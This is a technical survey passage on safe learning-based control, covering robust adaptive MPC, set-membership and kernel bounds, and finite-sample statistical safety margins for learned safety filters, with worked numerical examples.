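Robust adaptive MPC combines the shrinking parameter set with a tube. In the version of Tanaskovic and colleagues, each time step has four parts:

1. Measure the output and update the parameter set.
2. Choose a nominal model from the set.
3. Find a plan that minimises the cost predicted by the nominal model and satisfies the constraints for every model in the set and every disturbance within the noise bound.
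4. Apply the first input of the plan, then start again.

The nominal model appears only in the cost, so a poor choice worsens performance but does not affect safety. Tanaskovic and colleagues considered minimising the worst-case cost instead, but rejected it because, with a large initial set, it would lead to very small inputs. Such inputs give little information about the system, so the set would shrink slowly and the controller would stay cautious.

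Their method applies to systems that are stable without control. According to Köhler and colleagues, Lorenzen, Cannon and Allgöwer extended the method to general linear state-space models in 2019. Lu and Cannon then developed a version with a more flexible tube, and the algorithm of Lu and colleagues builds on that version.

The proof of recursive feasibility needs only one addition to the one for known dynamics. At time $t$ the controller has planned inputs $Kx + v_k$ and a tube of sets $X_0, \dots, X_N$ such that

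$$A(\theta)x + B(\theta)(Kx + v_k) + w \in X_{k+1} \quad \text{for every } x \in X_k,\ \theta \in \Theta_t,\ w \in W.$$

The last set, $X_N$, is invariant under the feedback $Kx$ for every $\theta$ in $\Theta_t$. Since $\theta^*$ is in $\Theta_t$, the next measured state lies in $X_1$. The controller can reuse the tube $X_1, \dots, X_N$ and repeat $X_N$ at the end. Each condition on this shifted tube held for every parameter in $\Theta_t$, so it holds for every parameter in the smaller set $\Theta_{t+1}$. The next problem therefore has a solution, and the induction continues.

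If the set could grow again, this argument would fail, because the old plan might violate the constraints under a readmitted parameter. The set can grow with some estimators, such as recursive least squares with forgetting, which gradually discounts old data. *Adaptive model predictive control for constrained, linear time varying systems* (2017) includes a simulation in which adaptive MPC based on this estimator violates a constraint. For parameters that drift, Köhler and colleagues assume a bound on the change per step. They widen the set implied by each observation according to its age, and let the parameter set grow over the prediction horizon.

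The tube of Köhler and colleagues surrounds a path predicted with the midpoint of the cube, and the midpoint shifts when the cube shrinks. The new tube is narrower but sits in a different place, so their proof must also show that it stays inside the old one. It does, because the cube's midpoint can move no further than its half-width shrinks. In the scalar example, the midpoint moved from 1 to 1.15 while the half-width fell from 0.2 to 0.05, a change of 0.15 in both cases, so the new range of next states, 4.5 to 7, lies inside the old range of 3 to 7.

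The form of the tube determines the trade-off between conservatism and computing speed. Köhler and colleagues calculated the size of the tube after 14 steps for a mass on a spring with uncertain stiffness and damping. Lorenzen and colleagues' method gave 0.75 but needed 18,173 optimisation variables. Lu and Cannon's gave 0.83 with 266 variables, and Köhler and colleagues' gave 0.87 with 30. A cruder formula with fewer constraints gave 2.48, so simplification can also make the tube much larger. Updating the parameter set added only about 2% to the computing time of the corresponding non-adaptive controller.

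All of these controllers except that of Tanaskovic and colleagues require exact measurements of the state. *Output-feedback adaptive model predictive control for ramp metering* (2023), on controlling the flow of cars onto a motorway, drops this requirement and keeps intervals for the traffic state, the parameters and the demand. Its proof of recursive feasibility relies on the traffic model being monotone, a property that systems do not have in general. In a monotone model, larger values going in never produce smaller values coming out.

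### What the controller must know before the first step

Without prior knowledge of the dynamics, no first input is safe in the worst case, because some possible system would leave the permitted region immediately. Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2023), in *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems*, work out how much knowledge is enough. They study an unknown system $x(t+1) = f(x(t))$ that an experimenter can restart from chosen states. The function $f$ belongs to a known initial set $U_0$, and $U_k$ contains the functions in $U_0$ that still fit the data after $k$ experiments.

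Safe learning for a horizon of $T$ steps then has two requirements. The trajectory from each new starting state must stay inside the safety region for $T$ steps under every function in the current $U_k$. When learning ends, every remaining function must agree with the true one to within a chosen accuracy on all truly safe states.

For linear dynamics $x(t+1) = Ax(t)$ and one-step safety, a linear program finds the safe starting states. Let the safety region consist of the states with $h_i \cdot x \le b_i$ for each face $i$. A starting state $x$ inside the region is safe if

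$$\max_{A \in U_k} h_i \cdot Ax \le b_i \quad \text{for every face } i.$$

For a fixed $x$, the left-hand side is a linear program over the matrix $A$. Linear programming duality turns this maximum into a minimum over a set of weights. Each valid choice of weights combines the known facts about $A$ into a proof that $h_i \cdot Ax$ cannot exceed some number. The state is safe if, for every face, some weights bring that number down to $b_i$ or lower. One linear program can therefore search for the state and the weights together. If a disturbance with components of size at most $\bar w$ also acts on the system, the condition becomes

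$$\max_{A \in U_k} h_i \cdot Ax + \bar w \|h_i\|_1 \le b_i .$$

The extra term is the box margin from the first section. The noise bound also loosens $U_k$, because past data now give inequalities on $A$ instead of equations.

Learning can enlarge the set of experiments known to be safe. In an example from the paper, both state components must stay between 1 and 3. The diagonal entries of $A$ lie between 1 and 2, and the off-diagonal entries between 0 and 1. At first, the only starting state known to be safe is $(1,1)$. The true system takes it to $(1,2)$, which shows that the first row of $A$ is $(1,0)$ and that the entries of the second row add up to 2. The state $(2,1)$ could initially have led to a first component as large as 5, but it is now known to be safe. Testing it gives $(2,3)$, which determines the second row. A method that chose all its experiments in advance could only have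 used $(1,1)$ and would never have identified the system.

In the same example, if the prior range for one diagonal entry reached 2.1 instead of 2, even $(1,1)$ might lead outside the region, and no safe first experiment would exist. Any disturbance, however small, would have the same effect, because $(1,1)$ can already lead to the boundary.

When there is no noise, an algorithm by Ahmadi and colleagues can decide whether safe learning is possible. It repeatedly looks for a safe starting state that is not a linear combination of those already tested, because the system is linear and its response to any such combination is already known. If the algorithm finds no such state and several system matrices still fit the data, then no sequence of safe experiments can distinguish them. If safe learning is possible, $n$ experiments are enough for a system with $n$ state variables. This guarantee no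 longer holds with noise, because one experiment does not determine the response exactly.

The restarts are a strong assumption, because a drone or reactor in operation has to continue from wherever the last step left it. It must therefore stay safe for all time, which is much harder to check. Ahmadi and colleagues cite a proof that deciding whether a given state stays safe forever is NP-hard, even for a single known matrix, so they compute smaller sets of states that are certain to be safe.

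In practice, the initial set usually comes from physical knowledge. Tanaskovic and colleagues describe how to convert ranges for a system's gain, delay and response times into bounds on the parameters of their model. They also bound whatever the model leaves out and add it to the disturbance. Because the exact calculation is generally very difficult, they suggest approximating it on a grid and enlarging the results. The worst-case guarantee depends on whether the enlargement covers the grid's errors.

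### Exploration and safety

A worst-case proof of safety does not imply that the controller learns anything. In the scalar example, suppose the state stays within 5 and an adversary always chooses $w = (1 - a)x$ for the true value of $a$. The data then match those of a noise-free system with $a = 1$. Any candidate value of $a$, including the true one, requires a disturbance of at most $0.2 \times 5 = 1$ to produce these data. This is within the noise bound, so the parameter set never shrinks. The controller stays safe but never becomes less cautious. Guaranteeing that it learns therefore depends on some assumption about how the noise behaves within its bound.

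It also needs informative data, but good control tends to produce uninformative data. With the feedback $u = -x$, the next state in the example is $(a-1)x + w$, so a state that starts near zero stays within 1.25. Each observation in that range confines $a$ to an interval at least 1.6 wide. If the controller adds a random input of size up to $s$, the state can range up to $(1+s)/0.8$. Reaching $x = 5$, where a single observation can be much more informative, requires $s$ to be at least 3, and the safety limits must allow for that.

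Dean, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, make this trade-off explicit. Their controller applies $u = Kx + \eta$, where $K$ is a linear feedback rule that may also use past states, and $\eta$ is random excitation whose components never exceed $\sigma_\eta$. Because $\eta$ is bounded, the combination $B\eta + w$ is simply a larger bounded disturbance. If $\sigma_w$ is the noise bound, the new bound is

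$$\sigma_w + \|B\|_\infty \sigma_\eta .$$

The true $B$ is unknown, so the designer uses an upper bound based on the initial estimate and its maximum error.

The constraints need a further margin for model errors, which feed part of every deviation back into the system and so cause further deviations. If each pass through this loop multiplies a deviation by at most $\tau < 1$, the extra deviations add up to at most $\tau + \tau^2 + \dots = \tau/(1-\tau)$ times the original, which is 25% for $\tau = 0.2$. Dean and colleagues tighten the constraints to allow for this, and use convex optimisation to search for a feedback rule.

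Their guarantee has a worst-case part and a statistical part. The worst-case part covers safety during data collection. If the initial error bounds and the noise bound are correct and the design problem has a solution, the system satisfies its constraints at every step, for every disturbance sequence within the bound. The statistical part covers what the controller learns. It assumes that the noise has zero mean and is independent over time. After $T$ steps, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the least-squares estimates of $A$ and $B$ have errors of order

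$$\frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_\eta}\sqrt{\frac{n+d}{T}},$$

where $n$ and $d$ are the numbers of states and inputs, and the expression omits logarithmic terms and constants that depend on the system. Doubling the excitation has about the same effect as collecting four times as much data.

The designer combines the two parts by replacing the first controller with a better one based on the new estimates. Here $\delta$ is the probability that the error bound fails, so the second controller's safety guarantee is also only statistical. Some of the omitted constants depend on the unknown system, so, as Dean and colleagues acknowledge, the formula can't be used directly as an error bound in practice. Set-membership estimation on the same data would keep the guarantee worst-case, though perhaps with a larger set of models.

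In the simulated example, with states limited to $\pm 8$, inputs to $\pm 4$ and a noise bound of 0.1, the controller could safely add excitation of up to 0.5. The largest safe excitation fell as the limits tightened and rose as the model errors shrank. The performance guarantee requires stricter constraints, which no controller could meet when the model errors were 0.05 or more. When the errors were 0.03 or less, those constraints caused almost no loss.

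Lu and colleagues encourage exploration through the cost function instead. They use a number $\beta$ to measure how strongly a plan excites every parameter direction, and subtract $\gamma\beta$ from the cost, with a weight $\gamma$ chosen by the designer. In the scalar example, $\beta$ would be the sum of the squared predicted states, so this term would reward moving the state away from zero. Safety and recursive feasibility are unaffected because the term adds no constraints. But the controller replans at every step, so the planned excitation may never happen. The stability proof also requires $\gamma$ to be zero from some time onwards.

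### Unknown nonlinear functions

Set-membership estimation does not need linear dynamics. It is enough that the next state depends linearly on the unknown parameters:

$$x(t+1) = \sum_i \theta_i\, \phi_i(x(t), u(t)) + w(t).$$

The basis functions $\phi_i$ are known and can be as nonlinear as the physics requires. After each observation, the controller evaluates them and removes parameters as before. *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation* (2022) uses as its estimate the Chebyshev centre of the remaining set, which is the centre of the smallest ball containing that set. The ball's radius bounds the estimation error with certainty, so the method's safety guarantee holds with $\delta = 0$.

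Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Robust MPC for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Set-Membership Learning*, use basis functions in a min–max controller, which minimises an upper bound on the worst-case cost over all models that fit the data. They write the dynamics as $x(t+1) = A\,Z(x(t)) + B\,u(t) + w(t)$, where $Z$ is a known list of functions and the matrices $A$ and $B$ are unknown. For a robot arm with a flexible joint, $Z$ contains the four states and the sine of the link's angle. Each recorded step then gives one quadratic condition on the matrices,

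$$\|x(t+1) - A\,Z(x(t)) - B\,u(t)\|^2 \le \bar w^2 ,$$

and the parameter set contains all pairs $(A, B)$ that satisfy every condition. At each step, the controller computes a new feedback rule $u = K\,Z(x)$ by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices.

Wei and colleagues prove that, if the first problem has a solution and certain conditions on the design parameters hold, the state satisfies its constraint despite bounded disturbances and converges to an invariant set around the origin. Once the state is in that set, the controller keeps its last feedback rule. The guarantee does not fully provide safety from the first time step, because the parameter set comes entirely from an earlier experiment with random inputs, which the guarantee does not cover. The controller does not update the set afterwards. The method also places no limits on the input, and a badly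 chosen list of functions can invalidate the parameter set.

In simulations of the robot arm without disturbances during control, the method reduced the average cost by 37% compared with a fixed feedback rule. It took an average of 13.7 seconds to compute. The plotted runs last 10 seconds (100 steps of 0.1 seconds), so if the timed runs were equally long, the controller was too slow for real-time use.

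When no reliable list of basis functions exists, a limit on how fast the function can change may take its place. Suppose $x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + u(t) + w(t)$ and $f$ has a known Lipschitz constant $\ell$, meaning that $|f(x) - f(x')| \le \ell|x - x'|$ for all $x$ and $x'$. If $y_i$ is the observed next state minus the input after a visit to $x_i$, then

$$|f(x) - y_i| \le \ell\,|x - x_i| + \bar w \quad \text{for every } x.$$

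Each observation thus confines $f$ to a band that widens with distance from $x_i$. The true function lies in every band, so their intersection gives upper and lower limits on $f$. These limits only tighten as data arrive, so they are nested in the same way as parameter sets.

Lipschitz bounds tighten more slowly because each observation mainly constrains $f$ at nearby states. With $\ell = 1.2$ and $f(0) = 0$, $f(4)$ could lie anywhere between $-4.8$ and 4.8 before the earlier observation of 6.5 at $x = 5$, and must be at least 4.3 afterwards. The same observation leaves the range of $f(-5)$ unchanged at $-6$ to 6, whereas the linear model would have narrowed it to between $-6$ and $-5.5$. The amount of data needed also grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Ten observations can bring every point of an interval of length 20 within distance 1 of the data, but a four-dimensional cube with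 sides of that length needs 10,000, even if distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate.

Wei and colleagues make more limited use of a Lipschitz constant. Their method's basis functions are known, and the constant only bounds how large the nonlinear ones can be relative to the state.

Kernel methods assume a different kind of smoothness. A kernel $k(x, x')$ measures how similar two states are, and it defines a space of functions with a norm that is larger for functions that vary more sharply. Suppose $f$ belongs to this space and its norm is at most $\Gamma$. For any weights $c_i$, the estimate $\sum_i c_i y_i$ of $f(x)$ satisfies

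$$\Big|f(x) - \sum_i c_i y_i\Big| \le \Gamma\,\Big\|k(x,\cdot) - \sum_i c_i k(x_i,\cdot)\Big\| + \bar w \sum_i |c_i| .$$

The first term follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and is small when the visited states represent $x$ well. The second adds up the largest possible effect of the noise on each observation. With the linear kernel $k(x,x') = xx'$, the single observation at $x_1 = 5$ and the weight $c_1 = x/5$, the first term is zero and the second is $|x|/5$, so $f(x)$ lies within $0.2|x|$ of $1.3x$. This matches the interval from 1.1 to 1.5 that set-membership estimation gave for $a$ without the prior range.

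The Lipschitz and kernel bounds are deterministic, but each depends on a constant that finite data cannot confirm. Between any two visited states, the true function could have a spike steeper than $\ell$ allows or with a norm above $\Gamma$. Data can show that the assumed constant is too small, but a value large enough to be safe must come from prior knowledge, as must $\Theta_0$ and the noise bound.

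## What statistical proofs can guarantee from few samples

Statistical proofs use a set estimated from data in place of one that is certain to contain the noise or the model, so their guarantees can fail with probability $\delta$. The number of samples they need depends on what else the designer assumes. If the noise is Gaussian, the margin can be finite after a handful of steps, while a method that assumes nothing about the distribution needs at least 19 samples for $\delta = 0.05$. If the dynamics are unknown too, the proofs again rely on a prior bound on the model.

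### A filter that learns the size of the noise

Farokhi and colleagues study a system in which only the noise is unknown:

$$x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + g(x(t))\,u(t) + w(t).$$

The controller knows $f$ and $g$ and measures the state exactly. The disturbances are independent and Gaussian, with zero mean and an unknown covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Subtracting the predicted state from the measured one recovers each past disturbance, so after $t$ steps the controller has $t$ noise samples and the estimate

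$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=0}^{t-1} w(k)\,w(k)^{\top}.$$

Like the earlier safety filters, this one applies the safe input nearest to a proposed one. Here an input counts as safe if it keeps the next state within its limits for every $w$ in the ellipsoid

$$w^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}w \le \kappa^2, \qquad \kappa^2 = \frac{tn}{(t-n-1)\,\delta},$$

where $n$ is the number of state variables. By the ellipsoid formula from the first section, a limit $b \cdot x \le h$ tightens by $\kappa\,\|\hat\Sigma^{1/2}b\|_2$, which is $\kappa$ times the estimated standard deviation of $b \cdot w$.

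The estimate $\hat\Sigma$ uses only earlier disturbances, so the next disturbance $w$ is independent of it. For Gaussian noise, the average of $w^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}w$ is then exactly $tn/(t-n-1)$. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ times its average with probability at most $\delta$. The next disturbance therefore lies in the ellipsoid, and the next state is safe, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The argument works only for $t > n+1$, because the average is otherwise infinite or undefined.

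This guarantee is an average over all the data sets the controller might have seen, because its probability covers the past data as well as the next disturbance. If the data lead the controller to underestimate the noise, the risk is above $\delta$. Such data also shrink the margin, which makes the filter's problem more likely to have a solution. The proof shows a probability of at most $\delta$ that the problem has a solution and the next state is unsafe, but the probability of an unsafe state given that a solution exists can be higher.

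The filter does not ensure that its problem will have a solution at the next step. When there is none, Farokhi and colleagues suggest raising $\delta$ until one appears, but the theorem covers only a $\delta$ fixed in advance.

### How much of the margin comes from the inequality

Markov's inequality uses only the average of $w^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}w$. Chebyshev's inequality also uses the variance, and gives

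$$\kappa^2 = E + \sqrt{V/\delta}, \qquad E = \frac{tn}{t-n-1}, \qquad V = \frac{2t^2(t-1)\,n}{(t-n-1)^2(t-n-3)}.$$

It needs $t > n+3$ for the variance to be finite. Chebyshev's inequality rules out unusually small values as well as large ones, so the remaining disturbances form a shell between two ellipsoids, which is not convex. Farokhi and colleagues show that filling in the hole makes linear constraints no harder to satisfy, because if a disturbance in the hole violates a linear constraint, so does a disturbance on the outer surface in the same or the opposite direction.

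Neither inequality is necessary here, because statisticians know the exact distribution. For Gaussian noise $w^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}w$ follows Hotelling's $T^2$ distribution, which is a rescaled $F$ distribution:

$$w^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}w \;\sim\; \frac{tn}{t-n+1}\,F_{n,\,t-n+1}.$$

Taking $\kappa^2$ as the $1-\delta$ quantile of this distribution gives the smallest ellipsoid of this shape with the same guarantee, and it needs no further assumption. For three state variables and $\delta = 0.05$, the multiplier $\kappa$ is:

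| Samples $t$ | Markov | Chebyshev | Exact (Hotelling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | none | 44.1 |
| 4 | none | none | 10.7 |
| 5 | 17.3 | none | 6.8 |
| 7 | 11.8 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 8.7 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Limit | 7.75 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

If the covariance were known, the multiplier would be 2.8. At $t = 10$, estimating the covariance raises the exact multiplier by 1.1, and using Markov's inequality adds another 6.1. Most of the early conservatism therefore comes from the inequality, not the shortage of data. The exact multiplier also exists two steps earlier than the Markov one, although at $t = 3$ it is too large to be of much use.

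With a single limit in a fixed direction, the margin can be even smaller. The ratio of $b \cdot w$ to its estimated standard deviation follows Student's $t$ distribution, so the margin is the estimated standard deviation times the distribution's 95% quantile, which is 6.3 after one sample, 2.0 after five and 1.8 after ten. This shortcut fails if the direction depends on past noise, as it does when a robot's limits depend on its position. The ellipsoid avoids this problem because it covers every direction at once.

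### A version that works from the first sample

To cover the steps before $\hat\Sigma$ becomes invertible, Farokhi and colleagues add an assumption: the designer knows a number $\sigma$ such that the noise variance is at most $\sigma$ in every direction. They then allow half of $\delta$ for an error in the covariance estimate and half for the next disturbance. With probability at least $1 - \delta/2$, the true covariance satisfies

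$$\Sigma \preceq \hat\Sigma + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2n(n+1)}{\delta t}}\; I,$$

where $\preceq$ means that the variance on the left is no larger in any direction. For a limit with $\|b\|_2 = 1$, the margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\delta}\left(b^{\top}\hat\Sigma\, b + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2n(n+1)}{\delta t}}\right)}.$$

This guarantee holds from $t = 1$, but the margin is large. With $n = 3$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\sigma = 1$, it is at least 51 at the first step, even if the estimated variance is zero, and still at least 36 at $t = 4$.

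The prior bound does far better without any data. The average of $w^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}w$ is $n$, so applying Markov's inequality directly gives a margin of $\sqrt{n\sigma/\delta}$, or 7.75. Farokhi and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it follows from their formulas. For the learned margin to be smaller, the data must satisfy

$$b^{\top}\hat\Sigma\, b + \sqrt{480/t} < \tfrac12 .$$

This would take more than 1,920 steps if the estimated variance were zero, and it takes more than 3,000 if the estimate is 0.1, a tenth of the prior bound. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, it never happens, because splitting $\delta$ in two has doubled the factor in front. Since the noise is Gaussian, its exact distribution and the prior bound give a margin of 2.8 at time zero. The version that works from the first sample is therefore valid with almost no data, but at that stage the controller would do better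 to ignore the data and use the prior bound.

The full algorithm switches between the formulas. It uses the prior bound up to $t = n+1$ and Markov's inequality for the next two steps. After that it uses Chebyshev's inequality whenever

$$\frac{2(t-1)}{t-n-3} < \frac{n(1-\delta)^2}{\delta},$$

which is the condition for the Chebyshev margin to be smaller. The rule depends on the time and not on the data, so switching doesn't affect the probabilities. With three state variables, the Chebyshev margin is smaller as soon as it is available if $\delta$ is below about 0.17, and eventually if $\delta$ is below about 0.45.

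Farokhi and colleagues test the algorithm on a simulated wheeled robot with three state variables, two for its position in the plane and one for its heading. The robot drives from the origin to the point (75 m, 85 m), past up to ten circular obstacles. A simple proportional controller steers it towards the goal but does not account for the obstacles. For each obstacle, the filter draws a line between it and the robot and constrains the robot to stay on its side of that line in the next step. The test uses $\delta = 0.3$, $\sigma = 1$ and a noise variance of 0.1.

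At these settings the algorithm relies on the prior bound for the first four steps, then on Markov's inequality up to $t = 9$ and on Chebyshev's from $t = 10$. If the estimated variance equals the true one, the margin in a given direction is about 13 m at the first step and 9.6 m at the fourth. It drops to 2.2 m at the fifth and later approaches 0.9 m. Markov's inequality applied to the prior bound alone would have given a margin of 3.2 m from the first step.

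The paper plots one run, described as typical of many. The robot takes a more cautious path with the learned margin than without it, and is safer from collisions. The paper doesn't report how many collisions occurred over repeated runs, so the simulation doesn't test the guarantee. A permitted risk of 30% would be loose even for a single step, and the risk accumulates over a run.

### Weaker assumptions about the noise

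If the mean of the noise is also unknown, the Markov version needs one more sample before it starts, and its multiplier at $t = 10$ rises from 10 to 10.9. Sensor noise causes a longer delay. For linear dynamics, the filter can treat measurement errors as part of the disturbance, but consecutive prediction errors then share a measurement and are no longer independent. Farokhi and colleagues therefore use only every second prediction error, so with three state variables the guarantee starts at $t = 10$ instead of $t = 5$.

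For noise that isn't Gaussian, the proof replaces the exact properties of $\hat\Sigma$ with a known bound $\zeta$ on the average of $\|w\|^4$. If the noise is bounded, $\zeta$ can be the fourth power of the noise bound. The statistical and worst-case margins can therefore be compared directly in the one-dimensional example, where $|w| \le 1$ and the worst-case margin is 1. If the noise is uniform, its variance is 1/3, and for $\delta = 0.05$ the statistical margin falls towards $\sqrt{40/3} \approx 3.7$ as data accumulate. It therefore stays above the worst-case margin, even though it also assumes zero mean and independence and permits violations. If the mean is also unknown, the correction to the covariance doesn't vanish even with unlimited data.

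The noise may also differ from place to place, as wind does around buildings. Farokhi and colleagues divide the state space into regions and estimate a mean and covariance for each. A robot that enters a new region has no samples from it, so it faces the first-step problem again in the middle of a run. Data from neighbouring regions can help, but only if the designer knows how much the mean and covariance can change from one region to the next.

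### The fewest samples a distribution-free method needs

Suppose the designer assumes nothing about the shape of the noise distribution, only that the samples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This holds for independent samples from one distribution. Let $s_k = b \cdot w(k)$ measure how far each disturbance pushes towards the limit, and let the margin be the largest of the $t$ values of $s_k$ seen so far.

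The next disturbance breaks the limit only if its value is larger than all $t$ earlier ones. Among $t+1$ exchangeable values, each is equally likely to be the largest, so this happens with probability at most $1/(t+1)$. The margin is therefore large enough with probability at least

$$\frac{t}{t+1}.$$

This requires 19 samples for $\delta = 0.05$, 99 for $\delta = 0.01$, and 999 for $\delta = 0.001$. The number of state variables doesn't affect these counts. If there are several limits, $s_k$ can be the largest push towards any of them, with each push measured on a suitable scale.

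No rule that turns $t$ samples into a finite margin can guarantee a failure probability below $1/(t+1)$. For any such rule, we can build a list of noise values in which each new entry is larger than every margin the rule could produce from samples of the earlier entries. If the noise takes each value on this list with equal probability, the newest disturbance exceeds the margin whenever it is larger than all previous samples. The probability of this approaches $1/(t+1)$ as the list grows, so with 18 samples, every such rule fails more than 5% of the time under some distribution.

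Nearly the same construction works when the noise has a known bound. If a rule always gives a margin strictly smaller than the bound whenever all the samples are smaller than the bound, the list can be placed just below the bound. So for $\delta = 0.05$ and fewer than 19 samples, a controller that knows only the noise bound cannot always use a smaller margin than the worst-case one and keep a distribution-free guarantee. By that standard, robust optimisation is not conservative at the first time step unless the designer is willing to assume something about the distribution.

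Once there are enough samples, not knowing the distribution can add little to the margin. In the one-dimensional example with uniform noise, a designer who knew the distribution would use a margin of 0.9 at $\delta = 0.05$, and using the largest of 19 samples as the margin also gives 0.9 on average.

Conformal prediction generalises this argument. It sorts the $t$ values and uses the one with rank $(t+1)(1-\delta)$, rounded up. With 19 samples that is the largest, and with 39 it is the second largest. If the rank exceeds $t$, the margin is infinite.

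The method still requires exchangeability, which fails if the noise drifts over time or if the values are prediction errors of a wrong model, such as errors caused by an unknown payload.

### Guarantees for the data set actually observed

The 19-sample guarantee, like the ones above, is an average over data sets. For a continuous distribution, the largest of $t$ samples leaves a risk above $\delta$ whenever all $t$ samples fall below the $1-\delta$ quantile, which has probability $(1-\delta)^t$. With 19 samples and $\delta = 0.05$ this is 38%. A designer may prefer a two-part statement: with confidence $1-\beta$ over the data, the risk at the next step is at most $\delta$. This requires

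$$(1-\delta)^t \le \beta,$$

or 59 samples for $\beta = 0.05$ and 135 for $\beta = 0.001$.

The scenario approach extends this statement from one margin to an optimisation problem. It samples the uncertainty and looks for a decision that satisfies the constraints for every sample. A decision with more variables can fit the samples more closely, so the number of samples needed grows with the number of variables.

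Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour (2021), in *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees*, compare the scenario approach with a method that assumes Gaussian uncertainty. They consider a vehicle whose motion is certain and obstacles whose positions are uncertain. They begin by warning against treating estimates as exact. If a planner knows the variance but estimates the mean from samples, and sets the margin as if that estimate were true, the estimate will be too low half the time and the risk will then exceed $\delta$. Collecting more samples reduces the size of the excess but not how often it occurs.

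One remedy corrects separately for errors in the estimated mean and variance. Hotelling's distribution bounds the error in the mean, and a chi-squared distribution bounds the error in the variance along any chosen direction, each with confidence $1-\beta$. The planner then uses the Gaussian quantile for the permitted risk with a shifted mean and an inflated variance. For $\beta = 0.001$, the variance correction multiplies the estimated standard deviation by 3.0 with 10 samples and by 1.07 with 1,259.

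In simulation, a robot had to go around two walls of uncertain position, with at most a 5% chance of collision over a ten-step plan. Both methods got 1,259 samples, the number the scenario approach needed for its guarantee. Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour solved the problem 100 times with different samples and tested each plan on 100,000 new wall positions. Plans made with the true mean and covariance violated the safety constraint in about 4.8% of cases. The rate was 1% to 2% for plans made with estimates of these values and corrections, and below 1% for the scenario approach, whose plans also stopped furthest from the target.

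The scenario approach also produced a much larger problem, with 25,292 constraints against 132, and needed more computation as the number of samples grew, because every sample adds constraints. But the walls in the simulation were Gaussian, so the results don't show how the method that assumes this would perform if the assumption were false.

### Confidence regions for unknown dynamics

When the dynamics are unknown, the controller can no longer recover past disturbances exactly, because each prediction error mixes noise with model error. Farokhi, Leong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, extend their filter to this case. The system is $x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t)$, with unknown $A$ and $B$ and Gaussian noise of unknown covariance. They estimate the matrices by regularised least squares, which minimises

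$$\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\|x(k+1) - Ax(k) - Bu(k)\|^2 + \lambda\left(\|A\|_F^2 + \|B\|_F^2\right),$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The penalty $\lambda$ pulls the estimate towards zero and makes it unique even when there are too few data to determine the matrices.

The confidence region comes from a theorem that Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári proved in 2011 for a different learning problem. Let $\theta_i$ be row $i$ of the combined matrix $[A\;B]$, let $p$ be the number of states and inputs together, and let

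$$V = \lambda I + \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} z(k)\,z(k)^{\top}, \qquad z(k) = (x(k), u(k)).$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every row satisfies

$$\|V^{1/2}(\hat\theta_i - \theta_i)\| \;\le\; \sqrt{2r\,\log\frac{n\,\det(V)^{1/2}}{\lambda^{p/2}\,\delta}} \;+\; \sqrt{\lambda}\,s .$$

The designer must supply two constants: $r$ bounds the noise variance and $s$ bounds $\|[A\;B]\|_F$. The first term covers the noise and grows only logarithmically with the data. The second covers the bias from pulling the estimate towards zero. The region is narrow in directions that the data have explored, where $V$ is large. (The paper prints $r$ in place of $\sqrt r$ outside the root, and $\lambda^{n/2}$ in place of $\lambda^{p/2}$. Its own proof implies the form given here, and the printed one is too narrow if $r$ or $\lambda$ is below 1.)

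With no data, $V = \lambda I$ and the region is a ball around zero with a radius larger than $s$, so it contains every model the prior bound allows. Improving on that bound can take a while. In the scalar system from the previous section, $0.8 \le a \le 1.2$ and $|w| \le 1$. If the noise also has zero mean and is independent over time, the same theorem applies with $r = 1$. Regularising the estimate towards $a = 1$ instead of zero allows $s = 0.2$.

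With $\lambda = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the observation of 6.5 after $x = 5$ and $u = 0$ gives an estimate for $a$ of $1.29 \pm 0.64$. This interval contains the whole prior range, whereas set-membership estimation narrowed $a$ to between 1.1 and 1.2 with certainty. No choice of $\lambda$ would bring the half-width below 0.2 after one such observation, and with $\lambda = 1$ getting it below 0.2 takes 14 observations at $x = 5$. The comparison can change later, because how fast set-membership estimation narrows the range depends on how often the noise comes close to its bound.

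The filter turns the region into a margin. If the sizes of the permitted state and input add up to at most $d$, a limit with $\|b\|_2 = 1$ tightens by

$$\frac{d\,n\,\rho}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(V)}} + \sqrt{\frac{2rn}{\delta}},$$

where $\rho$ is the right-hand side of the confidence bound, computed with $\delta/2$ in place of $\delta$, and $\lambda_{\min}(V)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $V$. The theorem then gives a safe next state with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the filter's problem has a solution.

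This condition is very restrictive at the first step. With no data, the estimates of $A$ and $B$ are both zero. The predicted next state is then zero whatever the input, so the filter accepts either every input or none. The margin is larger than $n\,s\,d$, while every limit that touches the permitted region is at most $d$ from the origin. The filter can therefore accept an input only if $s < 1/n$, which rules out every unstable system, since these have $s \ge 1$.

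Farokhi and colleagues offer a less conservative version that replaces $d$ with the size of the current state and the largest permitted input. This version can start if the state is near zero and the input limits are initially tight, and the designer can relax them as the model improves. Pulling the estimate towards a trusted nominal model instead of zero would also help, since $s$ would then only need to bound that model's error.

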